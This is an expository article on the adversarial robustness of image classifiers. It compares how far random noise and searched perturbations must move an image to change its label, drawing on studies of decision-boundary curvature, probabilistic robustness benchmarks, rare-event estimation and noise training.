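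### The first theorem

In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) derived an ℓ2 result for linear classifiers. If a sphere centered on an image crosses the classifier's flat boundary, the boundary cuts off a cap. The cap's share of the sphere's surface is the probability that a random perturbation as long as the radius changes the answer. They bounded the largest radius that keeps this probability within a chosen tolerance. For a tolerance of 1%, it lies between 0.31√d and 1.07√d times the adversarial distance, where d is the input dimension.

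More precisely, the Gaussian formula predicts that the noise radius is √d/2.33 times the adversarial distance, since Φ(−2.33) is 1%. On MNIST, this ratio is 12. Fawzi and colleagues scaled every image to length 1 and trained a linear support vector machine to tell 4s from 5s. Its average adversarial distance was 0.08 and its average noise radius was 0.97, a ratio of 12.

They also tried polynomial kernels, which have curved boundaries. The distances were 0.19 and 2.15 with a kernel of degree 2, and 0.24 and 2.51 with degree 3. The polynomial machines were more accurate than the linear one and had boundaries two to three times as far away, but the ratios between the two distances, 11 and 10, were only slightly lower.

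### Partly random perturbations

Random noise and an unrestricted search are two ends of a range. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied the cases in between, which they call semi-random noise. Suppose an attacker receives m random patterns, each the size of the image, and may add only combinations of them. The attacker then searches for the smallest successful perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace. With m = 1, the attacker can choose only how far to go along a single random direction. When m equals d, the dimension of the image space, the search is unrestricted.

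For a flat boundary, the best available move is to follow the part of w that lies inside the subspace. Each of the m dimensions captures on average 1/d of the squared length of w, so this part has length ‖w‖√(m/d). The score therefore changes more slowly than under an unrestricted search by a factor of √(m/d), and the distance to the boundary grows to

a · √(d/m)

Restricting the attacker to fewer dimensions gives surprisingly little protection, because the required perturbation grows only with the square root of d/m. If m = 0.01d, the attacker has lost 99% of the dimensions but needs a perturbation only √100 = 10 times the adversarial distance. On CIFAR-10, this leaves the attacker about 31 random patterns to combine. For an image with a = 0.1, the perturbation would have length 1, an average change of less than five grey levels.

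Fawzi and colleagues illustrated this by hiding text in a picture. They restricted the perturbation to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes, a subspace with one dimension for every 228 in the image. They still found a perturbation too faint to notice that made a classifier label the picture "pineapple". The theorem assumes a random subspace, so it doesn't strictly cover this case, but it would predict a perturbation only about 15 times the adversarial distance.

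The distance to a flat boundary varies by only a few per cent between random subspaces when m is in the hundreds, but it varies greatly when m = 1 because some lines run almost parallel to the boundary. Along half of all random lines, the boundary is more than 1.5√d times the adversarial distance away, and along one in twenty it is more than 16√d times that distance away. The √d law therefore gives only an order-of-magnitude estimate for a single random direction.

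### Why the boundary must not bend too much

Networks have curved boundaries, and a random perturbation travels so far before reaching one that even a slight curve can matter. Along either a random direction in the attacker's given subspace or the best one, most of the movement is parallel to the boundary's flat tangent, and the distance travelled is roughly s = a√(d/m). Over that distance, a boundary that curves like a sphere of radius R departs from the tangent by about s²/2R, which equals a²d/(2mR). The flat calculation remains roughly right only if this departure is small compared with a, so R must be much larger than ad/(2m).

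The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues has a condition of exactly this form. They define curvature by fitting balls. At each point of the boundary between two classes, they take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and lies entirely on one side, choosing whichever side allows less room. The smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary is R, and the curvature κ is 1/R, which is zero for a flat boundary. Leaving out a constant that allows for unlucky subspaces, they require

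κ · a ≤ 0.2 · m/d

or equivalently R ≥ 5ad/m. At the limit of the condition, the boundary has departed from its tangent by a tenth of a. Apart from the variation between subspaces, the distance then stays between 0.875 and 1.45 times its flat-boundary value.

Two cases show what can go wrong without such a condition. In the first, a CIFAR-10 image lies 0.1 inside a sphere of radius 10, and everything outside the sphere belongs to another class. Moving sideways also leads out of the sphere, and half of all random perturbations of length 1.4 leave it. Only about 4 in 100,000 would cross a flat boundary at the same distance. In the opposite case, a small ball of another class lies close to the image. A search may find the ball at a distance of 0.1, but nearly all random lines from the image miss it, however far they extend. In their 2015 experiments, Fawzi and colleagues reported no noise radius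 for Gaussian kernel machines because these machines often confine one class to small pockets, and the radius can be infinite for an image outside them.

The condition is strict. For m = 1 and a = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, R must be at least 1,536, while the cube containing all possible images has a diagonal of only 55. For m = 0.01d, the requirement drops to 50. Deep networks are not guaranteed to have boundaries this flat. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) shows that in networks with random weights, the boundary can become exponentially more curved as layers are added. Whether trained networks have boundaries flat enough for the law to apply therefore has to be measured.

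### Measurements on networks

Fawzi and colleagues tested the √(d/m) law on LeNet, an early convolutional network, and on VGG-F and VGG-19, two larger networks for ImageNet. For each of 1,000 images per network, they picked a random subspace, searched it for the smallest perturbation that changed the network's label, and divided that perturbation's size by the predicted size. A ratio of 1 means the prediction was exact. The table gives the averages and standard deviations of these ratios.

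| Network and data | m = d/4 | m = d/16 | m = d/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

Across all the subspace sizes tested, the averages lie between 1.00 and 1.10, which is impressive agreement for a formula with no adjustable parameters. The large spread for MNIST does not mean the formula fails, because a hundredth of 784 dimensions is only about eight, and even a perfectly flat boundary would produce a spread of about 0.33 in a subspace that small. Both distances in each ratio come from searches that return upper bounds, so their errors may partly cancel.

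The experiment stops at m = d/100, so it doesn't test purely random noise. Franceschi and colleagues tested that case. They fitted one constant on a linear MNIST classifier, reused it for VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet images, and found that it predicted the network's tolerance of random noise well for every norm they tried. They then treated the rounding of pixel values as random noise, since it adds small errors unrelated to the classifier. Their formula predicts that coarse rounding should rarely change the label, and most images kept their label when reduced to as few as three bits.

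In another test, Gaussian noise was added to only the brightest pixels of 30,000 images. The noise needed for a 15% error rate was mostly between half and twice √d times the adversarial distance, as predicted. Images with large white areas sometimes tolerated more noise. White pixels often belong to the background, so the noise in those images may be systematically related to the directions the classifier uses, which would break the assumption of randomness.

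The curvature κ is hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions, so Fawzi and colleagues instead drew two-dimensional slices of the boundary, each spanned by an image's smallest adversarial perturbation and a random direction. The boundaries in these slices are nearly straight lines, except at corners where the regions of two rival classes meet. The corners don't affect the theorem, because its condition applies to the boundary between each pair of classes separately. Fawzi and colleagues also measured how much the boundary curves in one slice and found the curvature small enough to satisfy the condition for m = 0.001d. But κ is defined by the sharpest bend in any direction, and a slice along a random direction is unlikely to contain that bend.

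### The few directions that do bend

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) computed the curvature of the boundary along every perpendicular direction near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two networks, LeNet and NiN. The curvature was close to zero along most directions and large along a few. Where the boundary bent, it bent away from the image more often than towards it.

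This probably explains why the √(d/m) law works even though its strict condition may not hold. The condition limits curvature in the worst direction, whereas a random perturbation mixes all directions and meets something close to their average curvature. Using a corrected measure of curvature, Paiton and colleagues also found that the boundary bends much less within random subspaces than within subspaces built from adversarial directions. A boundary that bends slightly away from the image would also push the ratios in the table a little above 1, as observed.

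The strongly curved directions are largely the same for different images. Fawzi and colleagues estimated 200 of them from 100 training images. A random perturbation has about 0.25 of its length, or √(200/3072), in the subspace they span. Adversarial perturbations had 0.64 of their length there for LeNet and 0.60 for NiN. By the flat-boundary calculation, noise confined to this subspace should shift LeNet's score about 2.5 times as far as ordinary noise of the same length. Consistent with this, LeNet made many more errors under noise inside the subspace than under noise perpendicular to it.

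The network may hardly respond to changes in the remaining directions. According to *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018), moving an image in directions where the boundary is flat barely changes the class scores over a wide range of distances. Ordinary random noise lies mostly in such directions.

The boundary around an image is also more complicated than a single flat surface. Paiton and colleagues looked for the shortest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, then the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on. If every boundary were flat, a ten-class network would have at most nine around an image, one for each rival class. After each step, all the remaining directions would run parallel to the boundary just reached, so the search would find at most nine directions. Instead it found 50 for every image they tested.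 For about 90% of the images, the tenth direction reached the boundary within a distance of 0.25. This is hard to explain unless the boundary bends towards the image in some directions, and it also counts against the idea that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets.

A flat boundary also doesn't easily explain universal perturbations, single perturbations that change a network's answer on most images. The overview *The Robustness of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) reports that random noise has to be ten times as large as a universal perturbation to affect 90% of images. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) attributes much of the difference to curvature. If the boundary bends towards many images along the same direction, one perturbation in that direction can push them all across it.

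### How a search finds the direction

If only a narrow range of directions leads quickly to the boundary, random guessing is very unlikely to find one. For CIFAR-10 images, about one random direction in 70 million has a cosine of 0.1 or more with a given direction, and fewer than one in 10^190 has a cosine of 0.5 or more.

But an attacker who knows the network can calculate the direction. For a linear classifier it is w, and for a network w is replaced by the gradient of the lead, which is how fast the gap between the current class's score and a rival's changes with each pixel value. Measuring these slopes by changing one value at a time would take 3,072 extra evaluations on CIFAR-10 and 150,528 on ImageNet. Backpropagation, the procedure that supplies the slopes for training, computes all of them in one backward pass, working through the layers in reverse and multiplying their slopes together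 by the chain rule. This takes a small multiple of the computation needed to classify the image once, regardless of the number of pixels.

The overview by Fawzi and colleagues describes two ways to use the gradient. The fast gradient sign method computes it once and moves each pixel value by ε according to the sign of its slope. This is the best ℓ∞ perturbation for a linear classifier and a rough approximation for a network. DeepFool works in steps and treats the boundary as flat within each step. If a rival class's score is 2 points behind and the gradient has length 20, the estimated distance to that boundary is 2/20 = 0.1. DeepFool makes this estimate for every rival, moves to the nearest boundary, recomputes the gradients there and repeats until the predicted class changes. On two ImageNet networks, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, the perturbations it found were on average about 100 times shorter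 than the images, where an image's length is its distance from an all-black picture.

The repetition matters because the gradient at the image may not point straight at the nearest part of the boundary, and it can nearly vanish, as it did for the neural networks in the PDF experiments. A score can have a flat boundary without being linear. For example, the cube of a linear score has the same boundary, and its gradient still points along w wherever the score isn't zero. The flat slices are therefore weak evidence for the separate hypothesis that trained networks are close to linear.

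### Where the argument stops

The √d law relates two distances but does not explain the size of the shorter one. If the CIFAR-10 image had an adversarial distance of 5 instead of 0.1, the law would hold just as well. Noise would then need a length of about 277 to have the same 16% chance of success, but the gap would not have alarmed anyone because the chosen perturbation would be plainly visible.

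The 2015 paper by Fawzi and colleagues illustrates the point with artificial images that each contain either one vertical or one horizontal line. Every pixel is also slightly brighter in the images with a vertical line, and darker by the same amount in the others. A linear classifier can sort the images perfectly by adding up the pixel values, which detects the brightness and ignores the line. For images of 2 by 2 pixels with a brightness offset of 0.05, this classifier's adversarial distance is 0.1. A quadratic classifier that compares neighbouring pixels also sorts the images perfectly, but it detects the line's orientation, and its adversarial distance is 0.71 regardless of the offset.

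If the images grow while the offset shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, the linear classifier's adversarial distance stays at 0.1 and its tolerance of random noise keeps rising. The growing dimension explains the rising tolerance, but the adversarial distance is small because the classifier relies on a faint brightness difference. The same paper proves that the adversarial distance of any linear classifier is limited when the average images of the two classes are close together. When the classes are equally common, b is zero, and the classifier makes no errors, its average adversarial distance is at most half the distance between those two averages. The bound doesn't carry over to deep networks.

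Experiments on resolution leave the same question open. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) reduced high-resolution images to several smaller sizes, attacked a variety of networks at each size, and found that adversarial examples were easier to construct at higher resolutions. The √d law would produce this pattern if networks tolerated about the same noise per pixel at every resolution, because doubling an image's width and height quadruples d, which would halve the chosen change needed per pixel. But the law doesn't predict how much noise a network tolerates. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it unresolved whether the vulnerability comes mainly from high-dimensional geometry combined with the distribution of real images, or from the architecture of the networks.

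## How often does random noise actually cause an error?

If the decision boundary is flat, the chance that random noise changes a classifier's answer can be calculated from the image's adversarial distance. But real boundaries are curved, and searches for the adversarial distance can overestimate it, so the formula needs to be checked against a count of actual errors. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) attacked images, then added random noise several times the size of the attack to the same images and counted how many labels changed.

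### Two thousand draws per image

For most of the experiment, Sutton and colleagues used classifiers that choose between two classes. They divided CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and a set of German traffic signs into pairs of classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, and trained a separate convolutional network on each pair. They also tested two pretrained ImageNet networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, on 20,480 photographs.

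To attack each image that the network classified correctly, the researchers computed the gradient of the loss once and moved the image along it, trying 256 evenly spaced lengths between 0 and 5. They recorded the shortest length that changed the network's answer as the attack length. Then they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was 1, 2, 5 or 10 times that length. In thousands of dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies just beneath its surface, so almost every draw was about as long as the radius. An image counted as a failure if any of the 2,000 draws changed its label.

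The table gives their results on test images. For the first three datasets, the figures are medians over pairs of classes that are next to each other in the dataset's list. The noise rows include only images that the attack had fooled.

| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | ImageNet, ResNet50 | ImageNet, VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without perturbation | 95.8% | 99.4% | 98.5% | 70.8% | 66.5% |
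| Images the attack fooled | 90.0% | 53.0% | 77.0% | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Failed under noise at 2 times the attack length | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Failed at 5 times | 2.6% | 13.4% | 5.1% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Failed at 10 times | 40.6% | 57.4% | 36.1% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

At five times the attack length, more than 97% of the vulnerable CIFAR-10 images survived all 2,000 draws. An image counts as a failure if even one draw changes its label, and this also applies to the much worse 41% at ten times the attack length. Sutton and colleagues show two images that failed at ten times the length: a cat, whose label changed under 83 of the 2,000 draws, and an aeroplane, whose label changed under 4. The chance of an error from a single draw is therefore far lower than the percentages in the table.

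If none of the 2,000 draws causes an error, we can say with 95% confidence that the chance of an error is below about 0.15% per draw, but not that errors are impossible.

### Comparison with a flat boundary

If the decision boundary is flat, noise k times as long as the adversarial distance changes the classifier's answer with probability Φ(−√d/k). An average of one changed answer in 2,000 draws requires √d/k = 3.29, so k is about 17 for CIFAR-10, 16 for the traffic signs and 118 for ImageNet.

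Measured failures start much earlier than the formula predicts. At k = 10 on CIFAR-10, the formula gives about 1.5 hits per 100 million draws, so roughly 3 images in 100,000 should fail in 2,000 draws. The measured share is more than ten thousand times as high. For ImageNet, the formula gives less than one hit in 10^300 draws, yet ResNet50 failed on 2.5% of the vulnerable images.

Fashion-MNIST is harder to judge. With 784 pixel values, the formula predicts one hit in 2,000 when the noise is only 8.5 times as long as the adversarial distance. Practically every image should then have failed at ten times that distance, but 43% survived. Almost none should have failed at five times, but 13% did. The formula would therefore be wrong in both directions. However, Sutton and colleagues copied each greyscale picture into three colour channels. If the noise differed between the copies, the dimension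 is 2,352 and the required multiple rises to 14.7. The attack sizes they report support the larger dimension. For dresses against coats, the absolute changes add up to 50.06 on average and the ℓ2 length averages 1.76. The ratio is slightly above 28, the maximum possible with 784 values. So Fashion-MNIST probably departs from the formula in the same direction as the other datasets, with more failures than a flat boundary would produce.

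The most likely reason is that the attack overshot. It followed one gradient direction in a straight line, so the recorded length is only an upper bound on the adversarial distance, and the noise was a larger multiple of the true distance than stated. The results at k = 1 confirm this. If the recorded length were the true distance, no perturbation inside that radius could change the classifier's answer, yet 0.26% of the vulnerable test images of birds and cats were misclassified at k = 1.

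The overshoot needn't be large. On CIFAR-10 at k = 10, a hit in 2,000 draws becomes likely if the boundary lies at 59% of the recorded length. The corresponding figure is 30% for CIFAR-10 at k = 5 and 8.5% for ImageNet at k = 10. Moderate overshoots would be common and extreme ones rare, which fits the failure rates of 41%, 2.6% and 2.5%. A flat boundary at 31% of the recorded length would explain the 83 hits for the cat.

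Curvature can have the same effect. Noise causes more errors than the formula predicts if the boundary bends towards the image, as in the earlier example of a sphere, and fewer if it bends away or encloses only a small pocket of errors. Sutton and colleagues didn't measure curvature, so we can't separate its effect from that of overshoot in their data.

Differences between images also matter. The share of CIFAR-10 images that fail climbs gradually from 2 times the attack length upwards, and it varies greatly between pairs of classes. At 10 times the attack length, 4.7% of the vulnerable test images failed for deer against horses and 58.8% for dogs against trucks. If every boundary were flat and every recorded length exact, all images would have the same chance of failing at the same multiple, and the share that failed would jump from about 7% at 14 times to over 99% at 20 times.

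The experiment therefore confirms the main claim, that noise several times as long as a successful attack usually causes no error, but it is a poor test of the exact √d law. Fawzi and colleagues searched more carefully and found agreement with the law to within 10% in random subspaces, which is better evidence for it.

### What the theorems add

Sutton and colleagues also proved a series of results about why random draws so rarely find an error. The simplest concerns one image near a flat boundary. If the noise comes uniformly from a ball with a radius k times the adversarial distance, the chance of crossing the boundary is at most

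½ · (1 − 1/k²)^(d/2)

For k = 10, this chance is about 1 in 10 million on CIFAR-10. It shrinks exponentially with d, so the number of draws needed to find one error grows exponentially as images get larger.

This depends on holding k fixed. With a fixed noise strength σ per pixel value, the dimension no longer matters, as in the Gaussian formula. Sutton and colleagues note that fixed changes per pixel need separate treatment. Their conclusion that noise-based methods need exponentially many samples is therefore too broad. It doesn't automatically apply to randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image with σ fixed.

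Their next model includes the data, with each of two classes filling a ball of radius 1 and the centres lying 0.05 on either side of a flat boundary. The balls overlap heavily, but in 3,072 dimensions a random point's position along any one axis is typically within about 0.018 of the centre, so nearly every point falls on its own class's side of the boundary, about 0.05 away from it. The theorems guarantee an accuracy of at least 98.9% and that a perturbation of length 0.1 can change the answer for at least 98.9% of points.

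Random noise causes errors much less often than adversarial perturbations do. By direct calculation, noise of length 2.5, which is 50 times the typical distance to the boundary, causes an error about 15% of the time in 3,072 dimensions and about 3 times in 10 trillion in ImageNet's 150,528. The theorem's bound is loose in 3,072 dimensions, where it allows an error rate of up to 73%. The classifier in this model outputs a single input coordinate, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Adversarial examples can therefore be typical without the steep slopes that Szegedy and colleagues suspected, provided that the classes lie close to the boundary.

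The model also produces universal perturbations. A perturbation that pushes one point 0.1 past the boundary will also push another point of the same class across it with a probability of at least 96%. This is expected because all the points share the same flat boundary. In a network whose boundaries differ from image to image, universal perturbations require something else to align those boundaries, such as the shared curved directions described earlier.

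A more general theorem drops the assumptions about the data and allows the boundary to be a mildly warped plane. For noise ten times as long as the distance to the boundary, the theorem guarantees nothing once the surface slopes by more than about one unit in ten, because sideways noise could then cross the boundary.

### When the gap between the classes closes

Sutton and colleagues then constructed a case in which random testing works. Each class fills half a ball, with the flat faces facing each other and the boundary between them. If there is a gap between the faces, the chance that noise of a fixed length causes an error again falls exponentially with the dimension. If the faces touch, the chance does not fall to zero, and noise as long as the ball's radius changes the answer for about a quarter of points in any number of dimensions.

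They conclude that a margin between the data and the boundary keeps random testing from finding adversarial examples, even though a margin is normally a good thing. When the faces touch, a typical point lies only about 1/√d from the boundary, where d is the dimension. Noise of length 1 also moves a point about 1/√d towards or away from the boundary, so the point often crosses it.

In this case, the two lengths still differ by a factor of about √d, but errors from random noise are no longer exponentially rare. That change happens because the classifier becomes more fragile as the dimension grows, so it is no reason to prefer a small margin.

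### Training with noise doesn't move the boundary far

If random noise seldom triggers the errors, training on noisy images should seldom correct them. Sutton and colleagues tested this on nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes by adding fresh noise to every image each time the network trained on it. The table gives the medians over the nine pairs for noise drawn uniformly between −A and A for each pixel value.

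| A | Test accuracy | Correctly classified images the attack fooled | Average attack length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 94.8% | 95.3% | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 88.8% | 98.0% | 0.77 |
| 1.0 | 84.0% | 97.1% | 1.05 |

The attack fooled more images after noise training. Only the strongest noise, which can turn a black pixel white, raised the average attack length above its original value, and it also lowered accuracy by nearly 12 points. This gain may be partly an artefact because, as Sutton and colleagues point out, the less accurate network misclassifies many images that used to lie near the boundary, and these drop out of the average. Noise drawn from a ball of similar length gave much the same results.

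### Estimating very small probabilities

Two thousand draws are too few to distinguish an error probability of one in a million from zero. Plain sampling quickly becomes impractical as errors get rarer. Estimating a probability of 1.5 in 100 million to within about a quarter of its value takes around a billion draws for a single image.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, solved this with adaptive multi-level splitting, a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. They define s as the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class, so the classifier errs when s reaches zero. The procedure runs as follows:

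1. Draw N noisy copies of the image and compute s for each.
2. Keep a fixed share of them, say the tenth with the highest s, and note the lowest value of s among these as the current level.
3. Duplicate the survivors at random until there are N again.
4. Move each copy by a series of small random steps, accepting only steps that keep s at or above the level and that fit the original noise distribution.
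5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero.

Each full round multiplies the estimate by a tenth, and the last round multiplies it by the share of copies that have reached zero. For a probability of 1.5 in 100 million, there are seven full rounds and a final share of about 0.15. With 1,000 copies and 100 steps per round, this takes about 700,000 evaluations of the network. If the steps make the copies nearly independent, the estimate is about as accurate as one from the billion plain draws.

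The method needs no gradients, and when it finishes it produces misclassified inputs. If the true probability is zero, the level keeps rising without ever reaching zero, so Webb and colleagues stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen threshold and report zero. This zero is a statistical judgement, not a proof. The copies move towards inputs where the classifier is less sure, so they could miss a small pocket of errors surrounded by confident correct answers.

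### From a probability to a benchmark

Probabilistic robustness describes a single image. To score a classifier, one can average these survival probabilities over all test images or count the images that meet a standard. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) count an image as passing if the chance of an error is at most a tolerance ρ, for example 1%. They argue that a few rare perturbations account for most of the accuracy that worst-case training loses. They report that their training method beat every alternative by six percentage points on CIFAR-10 at a tolerance of 1%.

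Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) dispute that ranking in *PRBench*. They compared 13 training methods on 229 networks and seven datasets, and found that adversarial training, which trains on perturbations found by search, usually produces better probabilistic robustness than methods designed to improve it. They also suspect that the earlier evaluation mistakenly counted images that the network got wrong even without noise.

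Their results for one network design, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, show how much the measures differ. The noise is uniform and changes each pixel value by at most 0.03 (about 8 grey levels) or 0.1 (about 26). The survival rates cover only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. The last two columns multiply these rates by ordinary accuracy, which gives the chance that the network classifies a test image correctly both with and without noise.

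| Training | Accuracy | Survival at 0.03 | Survival at 0.1 | Accuracy under attack | Right both times, 0.03 | Right both times, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 61.7% | 0% | 92.6% | 58.5% |
| With uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 82.3% | 0% | 93.3% | 77.5% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 99.6% | 96.6% | 46.3% | 83.5% | 81.0% |

Noise training raises survival under the stronger noise by 21 points with almost no loss of accuracy, but it gives the network no protection against a deliberate search for perturbations that cause errors. Adversarial training improves resistance to both the noise and the search.

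But the claim that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free" depends on leaving out the images that the network gets wrong even without noise. Across all images, adversarial training scores nine points lower than ordinary training under the weaker noise, and it beats noise training only under the stronger noise. Zhang and colleagues are right that a network deserves no credit for keeping a wrong answer under noise, but a user who wants correct answers still has to count those images as failures.

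Under weak noise, most of the ordinary network's errors come from a small share of images. About 90% of the images it classifies correctly fail at most 1% of the time, so the other 10% must account for at least 60% of the errors. Hardly any images have a survival rate close to the 97.6% average.

The results of Robey and colleagues also show that a weak search can miss errors. Their network correctly classified 33% of images under one standard attack but none under a stronger one.

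Training can also raise probabilistic robustness while making a network easier to attack. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) presents a method that searches for training perturbations using noisy gradient steps, then gives slightly less weight to the most damaging ones. Compared with standard adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the method raised survival at a noise scale of 0.2 from 77.0% to 80.6% but lowered accuracy under a standard attack from 45.8% to 32.5%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, a larger network gained eight points of survival and lost almost seven points of accuracy under attack.

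They credit the weighting for part of the gain. But with their example setting, two training examples whose losses differ by 5 would differ in weight by only half a percent. When they removed the weighting, survival at 0.2 fell by three points in one comparison and rose very slightly in another, so the noisy search may matter more.

### Which noise, and for what purpose

All these figures depend on the distribution the perturbations are drawn from. Independent noise at each pixel is convenient, but cameras and microscopes also blur images and change their brightness, which alters many pixels together. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, measured survival under such changes for networks that sort microscope images of bowel tissue into nine classes. A ResNet-18 with 90.7% accuracy on clean images had a survival rate of 66.0% on out-of-focus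 images and 40.2% under motion blur. A ResNet-50 did better on out-of-focus images, at 72.3%, but no better under motion blur. The study didn't test independent pixel noise, but a laboratory whose slides move during imaging would have little reason to rely on a high score for such noise.

Probabilistic robustness is the right measure when perturbations arise without reference to the classifier, their distribution is known, and some rate of failure is acceptable. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises obstacles for a self-driving car. No such network will be perfect, so an error probability helps a manufacturer decide whether the car is safe enough, if the test noise resembles the camera's noise, while a proof that at least one bad input exists does not. The acceptable probability also depends on how often the system runs. At 30 frames per second with independent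 noise, an error probability of one in a million per frame means an error about every nine hours.

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object that the tolerance ρ is one more arbitrary number to justify. They add that no finite sample can verify that an image meets it, so any practical guarantee also needs a confidence level, which makes the guarantee hard to interpret. This complaint is fair for pass marks, but weaker against reporting the estimated error probability with its uncertainty.

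This measure is misleading when someone can choose the perturbation. In the benchmark above, the network trained on uniform noise was robust to 99.1% of the weaker random perturbations but classified none of the attacked images correctly. An attacker doesn't pick perturbations at random, so the rarity of errors under random noise offers no protection.

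## Are errors under noise and adversarial examples the same errors?

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that errors under random noise and adversarial examples come from the same defect, even though noise has to be much larger than an adversarial perturbation before it causes errors. They held that both kinds of error belong to the same region of the error set, and that an adversarial search finds the point in that region nearest to the image. They assumed that noise leaves an image's true class unchanged, so they counted any change from a correct answer as an error.

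### From an error rate to a distance

If the boundary is flat and lies at distance a, Gaussian noise causes an error with probability μ = Φ(−a/σ). Solving for the distance gives

a = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. It is negative when μ is below one half, so the distance comes out positive. A single error rate, measured in noise of known strength, therefore fixes the distance to the nearest error.

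Suppose a classifier misclassifies 1% of an image's noisy copies at σ = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. The typical distance from the image to its noisy copies grows with the number of dimensions. In three dimensions it is about 0.17, so most copies are closer than the nearest error. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 it is about 5.54, 24 times the distance to the nearest error. A perturbation of length 0.23 changes a CIFAR-10 image by only about one grey level per value.

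Reducing the error rate under noise moves the boundary surprisingly little. If the rate fell from 1% to one in a million, the distance to the nearest error would grow only from 0.23 to 0.48.

### How closely networks follow the formula

For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise strength at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps and shrinks the perturbation whenever it exceeds a size limit. Here the limit was an ℓ2 length of 1. If the decision boundary is flat, the distance from the image to the nearest error should be 2.33 times the noise strength.

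The experiments covered CIFAR-10 networks trained normally, with noise, or adversarially, and an ImageNet network, Inception v3, trained with and without noise. Most results lay close to the predicted line, so the errors were about as near to the images as one would expect from the networks' performance in noise. However, each plotted point was a median over 50 images, which could hide individual exceptions, and the search gives only upper bounds on the distance to the nearest error.

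Noise training and adversarial training both increased the amount of noise a network tolerated and the distance from an input to the nearest error. Noise training increased noise tolerance more, while adversarial training increased the distance more. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the line relating the two, with errors further away than its noise tolerance implied.

By contrast, Sutton and colleagues' noise training gave little protection. Ford and colleagues trained larger networks, varied the noise strength from image to image, and used a repeated search to measure the distance to the nearest error, so they could detect modest gains that barely change the number of fooled images.

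An adversarially trained MNIST network is a clear exception to the formula. It resisted small ℓ∞ perturbations but classified only 78.2% of digits correctly in noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. This is probably because it had learned to threshold each pixel, treating it as black or white. Small changes then have no effect, but a change that pushes a pixel past the threshold has a large effect. Adversarial training can therefore remove nearby errors while adding errors under noise.

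The connection is also weaker for other kinds of image damage. The table gives the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks, averaged over five severity levels.

| Training | Speckle noise | Fog | Reduced contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.8% | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| Adversarial | 81.8% | 72.7% | 77.0% |
| Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.1 | 91.1% | 71.5% | 58.9% |

Both special forms of training helped with speckle noise but hurt performance under fog and reduced contrast. So if noise errors and adversarial examples are the same errors, errors under fog are at least partly different.

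Ford and colleagues also tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken. These defences had hidden the gradient used to search for errors without moving the errors farther from the images, and none of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Measuring errors in noise is therefore a useful check on a claimed defence that takes little compute, although the MNIST network shows that a defence can fail this check even when it does move errors farther away.

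### Slices through the error set

Ford and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices of the image space to see whether the two kinds of error lie in the same region. Each of the main slices passes through an original image, an error found with noise, and an error found by search.

One slice starts from an ImageNet photograph of a panda. With noise at σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". By the formula, the nearest image with that wrong label should be 0.246 from the photograph, and a search aimed at that class found one at a distance of 0.189. The noisy copies are about 31 from the photograph. In the slice, the error found by the search and the error under noise lie in one connected region with a nearly straight edge.

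The formula predicts the distance well, but it is much less accurate when used to predict the error rate from the distance. With a flat boundary at a distance of 0.189, about 0.9% of the noisy copies would be classified as poodles, nine times the measured rate.

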